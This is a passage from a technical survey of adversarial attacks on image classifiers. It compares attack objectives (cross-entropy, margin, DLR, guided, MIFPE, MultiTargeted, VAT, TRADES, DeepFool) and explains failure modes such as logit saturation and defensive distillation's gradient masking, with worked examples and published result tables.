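His most useful measurement for understanding PGD is the angle between successive gradients. After the first step, the cosine of that angle averaged 0.76 (about 41 degrees) on the network trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.20 (about 79 degrees) on the network trained with a budget of 0.2. That step covered only a quarter of the attack's budget, so on a network like the second, a single gradient would be a poor guide to the rest. The measurement comes from one small architecture, and it compares the gradients themselves, whereas the max-norm attack uses only their signs.

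## When lowering the correct class's likelihood fails to cause an error

FGSM, BIM and PGD all raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as lowering the likelihood of the correct class. But the attacker wants an error, which requires a negative margin. The loss is only a surrogate for the margin, and an output with a higher loss can also have a higher margin, as the earlier example of cat, dog and fox showed. With the correct class listed first, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give a right answer at a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give an error at a loss of 0.80. An attacker who could reach both outputs and chose the one with the higher loss would fail to cause an error.

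### How far the loss settles the answer

If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can match it, so the classifier is right. If its probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the other classes' probabilities total more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them exceeds 1/K and the classifier is wrong. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) therefore guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above ln K guarantees an error. Between these limits, the classifier may be right or wrong. The limits coincide for two classes, but the range between them is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

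*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example close to both limits. With ten classes, one output might assign 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one rival and 0.10 to each of the rest, while another assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a single rival. The first output has the higher loss, 2.21 compared with 0.71, but only the second is an error.

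Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the loss having been chosen for training. Every error has a loss of at least ln 2, so a developer who makes the average loss small enough also limits the number of errors. An attacker who raises the loss isn't guaranteed an error. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can grow arbitrarily large without an error, but that is true only if the number of classes grows too. For a fixed number of classes K, any loss above ln K guarantees an error.

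Their example compares two outputs but doesn't show that one network could produce both outputs within a perturbation budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs and an L2 budget of 0.8. The loss is highest at the perturbation (0, 0.8), where the classifier is still right, while maximising the negative of the margin leads to (0.57, 0.57), which causes an error. A simple linear classifier behaves the same way. Let its inputs be u and v, both starting at 0, and let its logits be 1 for the correct class, v + u for wrong class A and v − u for wrong class B.

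| Perturbation (u, v) | Logits | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0.8) | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.97 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 1, 1.13, 0 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.92 |

No perturbation of length 0.8 gives a higher loss than the one in the second row. Raising both rival classes together lowers the correct class's probability the most, but neither rival becomes more likely than the correct class.

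This also limits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD, because it concerns only how high the loss gets. Even an attack that always found the highest loss among the allowed perturbations could fail on some images that an attack with a different objective would cause the model to misclassify.

### What the gradient of the loss adds up

The same disagreement appears in the gradient, which is all that FGSM uses. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

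L = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to each logit z_j is the probability p_j, so the gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −∇z_y + p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K

The probabilities add up to one, so −∇z_y equals −(p_1 + … + p_K)∇z_y. Pairing the terms class by class cancels the correct class's own term and leaves

∇L = the sum, over all wrong classes j, of p_j(∇z_j − ∇z_y)

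Each bracketed term is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the correct class and class j. The gradient of the loss is a sum of these directions, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes.

With two classes there is only one bracket, so the gradient of the loss is a positive number times the gradient of the negative margin. Taking the sign removes that positive factor, so increasing the loss and reducing the margin give the same perturbation. The two can differ only when there are three or more classes.

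In the earlier photograph of a cat, dog has a probability of 0.114 and fox 0.042. Suppose a pixel has weights of 0 for cat, 1 for dog and −4 for fox. The derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel is 0.114 × 1 + 0.042 × (−4), or about −0.05, so FGSM darkens the pixel. This raises fox's score and lowers dog's, although dog is the more probable of the two. An attacker who only wanted to narrow the gap between cat and dog would brighten the pixel.

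In the linear example above, the mixture cancels in the u direction because the derivative with respect to u is p_A − p_B, which is zero at the start. Under a max-norm budget of 0.8, FGSM therefore moves only v and reaches the logits 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the correct class still has the highest logit. Moving both inputs by 0.8 would have given 1, 1.6 and 0, which is an error. BIM also fails, because the two rivals have equal logits at every step, but PGD's random start would break the tie.

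*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for PGD. The first gradient may lead towards one wrong class when only a different one has a decision boundary within the budget. Random starts help, but each extra run adds computation.

The mixture does little harm when one incorrect class holds nearly all the remaining probability. It matters most when several incorrect classes are about equally likely, or when many unlikely ones together have more total probability than the most likely incorrect class.

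### Saturation

A second failure comes from the way computers store numbers. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the classifier's answers, so it neither creates nor removes adversarial examples. But it changes the probabilities a great deal. Multiplying the cat's logits of 4, 2 and 1 by 10 lowers the probability of dog from 0.114 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Most neural-network programs use single precision, a 32-bit format in which the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Once the correct class's logit exceeds the next largest by about 17, the class's probability, p_y, rounds to exactly 1. A program that follows the formula in Croce and Hein computes the gradient as (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of p_j∇z_j over the wrong classes. When p_y rounds to 1, the first term becomes zero, but the second stays nonzero at much larger logit gaps because the format can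 store positive numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵.

The computed gradient is still nonzero, but it omits the term for the correct class's logit. Suppose a pixel in the rescaled example has weights of 30 for cat, 10 for dog and 0 for fox. Brightening it would raise cat's lead over dog, so the true derivative of the loss is negative. Without the cat term, the computed derivative is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel.

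At larger gaps, the whole gradient is zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the threshold at 16.64 in half precision (16 bits), 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits).

The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the perturbation stays the same even if a confident network shrinks every derivative by a factor of a billion. But if a derivative rounds to zero, its sign is also 0 and the pixel doesn't move. When a network is so saturated that every derivative rounds to zero, FGSM returns the original image, and the tester counts the failed attack as a success for the defence.

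Rounding error can also give a pixel's derivative the wrong sign when the derivative is the sum of large terms that nearly cancel. An attack that used the raw gradient would move such a pixel very little, but the sign step moves it by the full amount.

Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained with neural level sets. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, nearly every component of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits left the network's predicted classes unchanged but restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of the network's robustness.

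Such extreme cases are rare among the networks that Yu and Xu examined. In the neural level sets network, the gaps between the two largest logits were mostly in the thousands. In a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, they stayed below about 10, and in a third network they stayed below 1.

Yu and Xu argue that rounding weakens attacks on the other networks as well. To test this, they rescaled the logits at each step of PGD to set the gap between the two largest to a chosen value, T. On the TRADES network, the attack worked best with T near 1 and was weaker at higher and lower values. The curves were similar in half, single and double precision, except for the point at which the attack failed completely, so they concluded that higher precision does not solve the problem.

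That result also counts against the rounding explanation. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision, so if they were weakening the attack, switching to double precision should have improved it noticeably. Changing T also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. A small T spreads the weight over all of them, while a large T concentrates it on the most likely one. This change in weighting could explain the curve without any rounding error.

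### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, a defence that at first seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner describe the method and show why the result was misleading. It uses a softmax with a "temperature" T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
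2. Run the training images through it, at the same temperature, and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
3. Train a second network of the same design, again at that temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The designers hoped the richer labels would remove the network's blind spots by preventing overfitting. But training still favors confident outputs, and because the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. These logits stay large when the division is removed in step 4. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

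At that scale most of the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, and so do the gradients. This explains why the reported protection grew with temperature. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Distilled networks still had adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner found one for every image with their own attacks, which use logits instead of probabilities. On MNIST, distillation raised the average L2 perturbation they needed only from 1.76 to 2.2 and the average max-norm perturbation from 0.16 to 0.18. They concluded that distillation adds almost nothing, which is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the average max-norm perturbation rose from 0.013 to 0.023.

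Carlini and Wagner report that the L-BFGS attack also works again if it divides the logits by T. The same division stops FGSM's gradients from vanishing, but distillation still protects against FGSM, and they could not explain why. Saturation therefore accounts for only part of FGSM's failure on these networks.

An attack can also fail even if it uses logits. An older attack that changes a few pixels at a time failed on distilled networks even in its logit version. It looks for pixels that raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of all the others, weighting every class equally. This makes it sensitive to differences that don't affect the classifier's answer, and distillation magnifies those differences. For example, the attack would reject a change that raised the target's logit by 10 and that of a very unlikely class by 15, even though the second increase wouldn't alter the answer.

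### Attacking the margin directly

The obvious remedy is to maximise the quantity that decides the answer:

L_margin = (highest wrong logit) − z_y

The negative margin, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y, is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the highest-scoring wrong class, and contains no probabilities that could round to zero. Robey and colleagues prove that if the objective's maximum within the budget is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error, and that otherwise the budget contains no adversarial example. However, a gradient attack may stop at a lower local maximum, as it may with cross-entropy, and the guarantee does not apply there.

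Much of the margin loss's reputation comes from an experiment in which Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses. Their attack seeks the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class, by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the loss. They tested each loss on 1,000 random cases, with 20 searches for a good value of c and 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. These are the MNIST results for randomly chosen targets, with their preferred way of keeping pixels in range:

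| Loss | Success rate | Average L2 size when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithmic loss on the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

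Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and chose the margin between logits. Their results don't support their claim that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven. Attacks using cross-entropy succeeded every time, with perturbations about 25% larger than the margin loss needed, while three of the losses built on probabilities failed in about half the cases.

They explain this by observing that logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, so the target's probability hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. The average gradient they measured was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so no single value of c could suit both. This explanation fits the losses that use the probability itself. It fits cross-entropy less well, because taking the logarithm makes the gradient of −log p large when the target is unlikely, which may be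 why cross-entropy never failed in their test.

For FGSM and PGD the evidence is indirect. They have a fixed perturbation budget and no constant c to balance, and they usually lower the correct class's likelihood instead of raising a target's. In these untargeted attacks, the cross-entropy gradient is weakest at the start, when the network assigns the correct class a high probability.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

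The margin loss still depends on scale, so a network with extreme logits could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

L_DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences in the DLR loss unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both differences equally, so their ratio stays the same. For the cat, the DLR loss is −2/3 whether the logits are 4, 2 and 1 or 40, 20 and 10, whereas the margin loss goes from −2 to −20. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive only when the classifier makes an error. The DLR loss needs at least three classes.

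Croce and Hein chose the denominator of the DLR loss to favour outputs in which the top two logits are close together and well above the third. However, an attacker can also raise the loss by increasing the denominator, without getting closer to an error. If fox's logit falls from 1 to −2 and the others stay the same, the loss rises from −0.67 to −0.33, but cat still leads dog by 2.

They compared the three losses on the same 43 networks that they had used to test Auto-PGD. These are the average robust accuracies, meaning the share of images that the networks still classified correctly under attack:

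| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average by about four and a half points. This was about five times the effect of keeping cross-entropy and replacing a sensible fixed step with Auto-PGD's adaptive one, which lowered the average by less than one point.

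These averages can hide a few large failures. If cross-entropy left accuracy 39 points too high on one network, the average over 43 networks would shift by only 0.9 points. Croce and Hein preferred DLR to the margin loss for this reason. On individual networks, the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and never beat it by more than 5 points. On networks trained against L2 attacks, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

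### The guided loss

Sriramanan and colleagues changed the loss so that the first steps are more likely to lead towards the right class. With p(x) for the list of probabilities at the original image and p(x′) for the list at the current one, their guided loss is

L_guided = (highest wrong probability) − p_y + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

Both p_y and the highest wrong probability are taken at x′. The last term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, so it grows when the network's output moves away from its original output in any direction. Its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most, so a class whose probability rises early is pushed higher. This effect has been compared to momentum.

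The attack starts by moving every pixel by +ε or −ε at random, because at the original image the difference between the lists is zero and the extra term has no slope. The weight λ then falls steadily to zero, so the final steps use only the margin between probabilities. The idea comes from graduated optimisation, which first climbs a smoothed version of a difficult function and gradually restores the original. On a network trained with FGSM, plots of the loss around an image were visibly smoother with the extra term.

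Since every part of this loss uses probabilities, saturation can disable it just as it disables cross-entropy.

### Newer losses and how they compare

Yu and Xu's remedy for saturation keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the logits first:

L_MIFPE = cross-entropy computed from T · z/Δ

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and T is 1. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The name stands for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors". For the cat, the gap is 2, so the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and they would be the same if the original logits were all multiplied by any positive constant.

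The rescaling has another effect that may be just as useful. Near a decision boundary, it makes the loss concentrate on the nearest rival, as the margin loss does, while further away the loss still takes the other classes into account. If the logits are 2.2 for the correct class, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, ordinary cross-entropy gives dog 2.7 times as much weight as fox. Dividing by the gap of 0.2 turns the logits into 11, 10 and 5, which gives dog about 148 times as much weight as fox.

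In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value recomputed at every step to maximize the useful part of the gradient. They compared this version, T-MIFPE, with the earlier losses, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The ranking of the losses varies across four of their networks, the first three of which classify CIFAR-10 images and the last ImageNet photographs. MMA is another training method meant to make networks robust.

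| Loss or attack | Neural level sets | TRADES | MMA | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 55.21% | 47.69% | 32.16% |
| Margin | 40.07% | 53.94% | 48.66% | 32.24% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 54.11% | 48.69% | 32.80% |
| Guided | 79.69% | 53.38% | 48.07% | 29.72% |
| MIFPE | 40.15% | 53.27% | 47.24% | 30.06% |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12% | 53.27% | 47.05% | 30.08% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% | 53.08% | 39.76% | 29.22% |

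On the neural level sets network, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported nearly twice the real robustness. The guided loss failed in the same way, as expected for a loss that uses probabilities. On the other three networks in the table, the losses gave results within 3.1 points of each other. The margin loss did better than cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested with a max-norm budget, but worse on all five MNIST networks.

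The 2025 refinement improves very little on MIFPE. Its largest gain on CIFAR-10 was about 0.2 points, and on both ImageNet networks it did slightly worse than MIFPE and clearly no better than the guided loss. Yu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to the margin between probabilities, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the probability of the most likely wrong class. They present it as a new loss, but it is the guided loss with λ set to zero. Its gradient is p_y times the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy attack plus p_max times the gradient of an attack that targets the most likely wrong class. The gradient therefore keeps some weight on the other classes early in the attack and concentrates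 on the most likely wrong class as p_max approaches p_y.

With both PGD and Auto-PGD, the probability margin loss reduced the accuracy of 29 highly ranked robust networks more than cross-entropy, the logit margin loss or DLR did. Its advantage over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet. In the same PGD tests, the logit margin loss did worse than cross-entropy on three of the eleven ImageNet networks. With a thousand classes, there are many similar wrong classes, and a loss that uses only the highest-scoring one may progress more slowly as that class changes. With PGD, MIFPE reduced accuracy more than the probability margin loss did on 28 of the 29 networks.

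These results seem to contradict Carlini and Wagner, whose attack failed more than half the time when it used a margin between probabilities. Two differences between the tests could explain why the margin worked better for Xie and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which tend to be very confident, while Xie and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, which are usually less confident. Carlini and Wagner's method also had to balance the size of the gradient against the size of the perturbation, whereas Xie and colleagues used a sign step, which ignores the gradient's size.

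An attack with a better loss can still miss many errors. In the table's MMA column, all six losses left the network with at least 47% accuracy, but AutoAttack, which uses several kinds of attack and at least 4,900 steps, lowered it to 39.76%.

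## Other objectives: a chosen wrong class, no label, or the smallest perturbation

Most of the attacks so far try to make a wrong class outrank the correct one while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit. Other attackers may want a particular wrong class, not know the correct label, or want to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Each case needs its own objective, but the attacks still use input gradients.

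### Raising a chosen wrong class

Kurakin and colleagues found many untargeted errors on ImageNet uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting mistakes, they aimed for the class that the network considers least likely for the original image. That class usually looks nothing like the correct one, so a dog might become an airplane. Writing y_LL for the least likely class, the attack is

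X_0 = X

X_(N+1) = Clip{X_N − α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y_LL))}

This method repeats the one-step targeted attack as BIM does, with the same step size and number of steps. The attacker doesn't need the true label, because the network's output determines the target.

In their later paper on ImageNet training, Kurakin and colleagues compared this attack with FGSM and BIM on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16 and full access to each network. These are the error rates:

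| Network | FGSM | BIM | Least likely class, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Inception v3, trained from a different random seed | 66% | 79% | 99% |
| Inception v3 with a different activation function | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

They give no reason for this order. The error rates count any wrong answer, not just the least likely class. The last column therefore shows that nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget, and that BIM failed to find one for about a fifth or more of the images.

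This order does not always hold, even within that paper. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five most likely. At a budget of 2, a normally trained Inception v3 kept a top-5 accuracy of 49.3% under the least-likely-class attack and 43.1% under BIM, so BIM was stronger. At a budget of 4, the least-likely-class attack was stronger, with 18.8% against 34.8% for BIM. Taking repeated steps also matters a great deal. A single step towards the least likely class at a budget of 16 left 29.5% of answers correct, an error rate of about 70%, close to FGSM's.

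Making a model predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget at which repeated sign steps succeeded against Inception v3 on ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.004 for an untargeted error, 0.01 for a random target and 0.03 for the least likely class, which the attack reached for 98% of images. A single targeted sign step often caused some error, but it reached a random target for only 2% of images and the least likely class for none, whatever the budget.

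### One attack for each wrong class

An attacker who will accept any error can still use targets, by attacking every wrong class separately and keeping whichever attempt works. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this a MultiTargeted attack. For each wrong class t, they run PGD from a random start on the objective

L_t = z_t − z_y

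where z_y is the correct class's logit. The margin loss is the largest of these differences at the current image, so an attack on it pursues whichever rival happens to be ahead.

That can lead the attack to a point where it fails. Suppose an image has one pixel, d is the change to it, and the budget is 1. Class A's logit minus the correct class's is 0.9d − 1, and class B's is −1.1d − 1. Within the budget, class A's logit stays at least 0.1 below the correct class's, but class B's is 0.1 above it at d = −1. The margin loss rises in both directions from d = 0, so if PGD's random start is positive, it ends at d = 1 and fails. The probability that at least one of two random starts succeeds is 75%. An attack on L_B moves to d = −1 from any start.

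The same reasoning covers any classifier whose logits are linear within the perturbation budget. Each L_t is then linear and has no local maxima below the global one, so one run per wrong class is enough to find the best perturbation. Gowal and colleagues simulated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where an error existed, two runs of PGD on the margin loss found it 96.16% of the time. When the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes, the figure fell to 92.39%. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so this weakness of ordinary PGD matters most for the networks that people most want to test. For deep networks, one run per wrong class is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

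The attack needs one run per wrong class, which is 9 runs for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. To save time, the attacker can target only the few wrong classes with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues compared this version with ordinary PGD, using the same number of gradient computations for both. With two targets, it beat PGD on all three ImageNet networks they tested and clearly beat it on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks.

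With far more computation, they obtained these accuracies on three public networks:

| Network and budget | Ordinary PGD | One attack per wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but they tuned PGD separately for each network and left the MultiTargeted settings fixed, which favours PGD. PGD did better on MNIST, where they found that the network is far from linear near the test images and that extra random starts help more than a choice of target. Each attack could use up to 1.8 million gradient computations per MNIST image, and PGD had 1,800 starts. PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% on the same network, so a gradient attack can match random search there if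 it starts often enough.

The choice of objective can also change which defence looks better. An ImageNet network with added "denoising" blocks looked more robust than a standard network of similar design under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack.

### Attacking without the true label

Some images have no label. Even when the label is known, using it can be a mistake, because a network trained on one-step perturbations can learn to read the label from them. To avoid this, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction:

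x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, ŷ))

Here ŷ is the class the network predicts for the original image. If that prediction is right, the step is the same as in FGSM. If it is wrong, the step moves the image away from that wrong class and may correct the prediction. This matters little to an attacker, because an image the network already misclassifies needs no perturbation.

They also tried raising the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

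H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the entropy is about 0.52. The maximum for three classes is ln 3, or about 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. Raising the entropy makes the network less certain but doesn't necessarily make it wrong, since the classes are only tied at the maximum and a confident wrong answer has low entropy.

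A third label-free objective compares the network's output before and after the change. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to train classifiers on large sets of images of which only a few had labels. For each image they looked for the perturbation r, within an L2 budget, that maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outputs:

D(r) = the sum, over all classes k, of p_k log(p_k / p′_k)

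Here p_k is the probability of class k for the original image and p′_k is its probability for x + r. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. If a perturbation changed the cat image's probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence would be about 0.26. The method then trains the network to make this largest divergence small, so that the network's output changes little near each image. The method gets its name from using the original output as a "virtual" label.

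The divergence equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss with p in place of the true label, minus a term that r doesn't affect. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p is almost the same as the true label, so the divergence is nearly the same as the ordinary loss.

### Why the divergence needs a random start

FGSM can't use the divergence, because the divergence has zero gradient at the original image and the sign step would leave every pixel unchanged. The divergence is smooth, never negative, and equal to zero at r = 0, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The derivative with respect to the logit of class k is p′_k − p_k, which is also zero at the original image because the two probabilities are equal.

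Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. Close to the original image,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. For an L2 budget, the perturbation that maximises this expression points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply. Computing H for an image would take far too long. But multiplying a random direction by H again and again turns it towards that eigenvector, a procedure called power iteration. If H multiplies the first of two pixels by 4 and the second by 1, then the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (2.4, 0.8), or (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling to length 1. A second multiplication gives about (0.997, 0.083), close to the eigenvector (1, 0).

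The attacker can get the product of H and a direction d from one gradient, computed a tiny distance away from the original image. With one round of power iteration, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image by ξd, where ξ is 0.000001.
3. Compute the gradient g of the divergence at that point.
4. Return to the original image and add the perturbation ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

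The last formula is the L2 version of FGSM, with the gradient taken at a point slightly away from the input. Miyato and colleagues found that using more than one round brought no substantial improvement. Trained on MNIST with only 100 labels, the method had an error rate of 1.36% on ordinary test digits, compared with 6.81% for random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rates were 14.87% and 18.56%. These figures show that the direction of the perturbation matters for learning from few labels, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

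One weakness of the method as an attack is that the approximation ½ rᵀHr has the same value for r and −r, so it doesn't distinguish moving towards the decision boundary from moving away from it. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) analyses this for a linear classifier with two classes and weights w. The divergence has two opposite peaks, at +εw/‖w‖ and −εw/‖w‖. For small budgets, the peak on the side of the boundary is higher, but the difference shrinks as ε³, while the peaks shrink as ε². If the classifier's score is 3, for example, lowering it by 1 gives a divergence of 0.031 and raising it by 1 gives 0.017.

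A single gradient does not show which of the divergence's two peaks is higher. If the random direction d slightly raises the score, the gradient of the divergence points towards raising it further, and the perturbation makes the classifier more confident in its answer. With two classes and a linear score, this happens for half of all random starts. It matters less in training, where the aim is to keep the output steady in every direction.

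### Where TRADES uses a label

TRADES, the training method behind one of the networks above, combines a labelled objective with an unlabelled one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs. The other is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They derived a training objective for two classes with one term for each part. The version for many classes is

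cross-entropy(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Only the first term needs the label y. The second pushes the boundary away from the training images, whatever their labels, and β sets the balance between the two. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) writes the search for δ as PGD with sign steps on the divergence. The search must start away from the clean image, because the gradient there is zero and the search would never move. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses TRADES as a baseline, with ten PGD steps and β = 6 on CIFAR-10.

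The loss used to find perturbations during training can differ from the loss used to train the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) kept TRADES as the training method and varied the loss used to find δ. Cross-entropy, which uses the true label, gave the best robust accuracy when training data were scarce, and the divergence did better when they were plentiful. The margin loss works well for testing a finished network, but using it to find δ during training caused noticeable gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't reliably lead attacks to the adversarial examples that still exist.

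### The smallest perturbation that causes an error

A fixed budget gives a yes-or-no answer for each image: either the attack succeeded within ε or it did not. The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues measured a distance instead. For a chosen wrong class l, they wanted the smallest perturbation r for which the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly, since the label doesn't change at all until it suddenly jumps. They replaced it with a penalty:

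minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The constant c sets the penalty on larger perturbations. If c is too high, the optimiser hardly changes the image and may never reach class l, while a low c lets it reach l with a larger perturbation than necessary. L-BFGS has to solve the problem again for each value of c. Szegedy and colleagues describe looking for the smallest c that succeeds, which appears to be a slip, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation and the attacker should want the largest c that succeeds.

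Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a much faster way to estimate the distance. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the decision boundary is a straight line at right angles to it:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

With more classes there is one boundary for each rival of the predicted class. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to every boundary as

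(predicted class's logit − rival's logit) / ‖gradient of that difference‖₂

DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundaries as flat near the current input, steps to the nearest one, computes new gradients there, and repeats until the prediction changes. Because the steps tend to end on the boundary, it finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the highest-scoring wrong class. For example, cat's logit might exceed dog's by 2 and fox's by 3. If the gradient of the cat–dog difference has length 1 and that of the cat–fox difference has length 3, the estimated distances are 2 and 1, so DeepFool steps towards fox, whereas an attack on the margin loss would start by stepping towards dog.

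DeepFool starts from the network's own prediction, so it needs no true label. It also chooses the wrong class itself, and Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can't aim it at a particular class. For a max-norm budget, the distance estimate has the L1 norm of the gradient as its denominator, and the step moves every pixel by that distance in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. This is an FGSM step whose size the attacker calculates from the logits instead of choosing in advance.

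Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks by the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image. The table gives the average ratio and the time per image:

| Network and test set | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
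| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | not tested | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool matched or beat L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. Its comparison with FGSM is less fair than it looks. For each network, the DeepFool paper used a single ε for all images, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. It also measured perturbations in the L2 norm, which FGSM is not designed to keep small.

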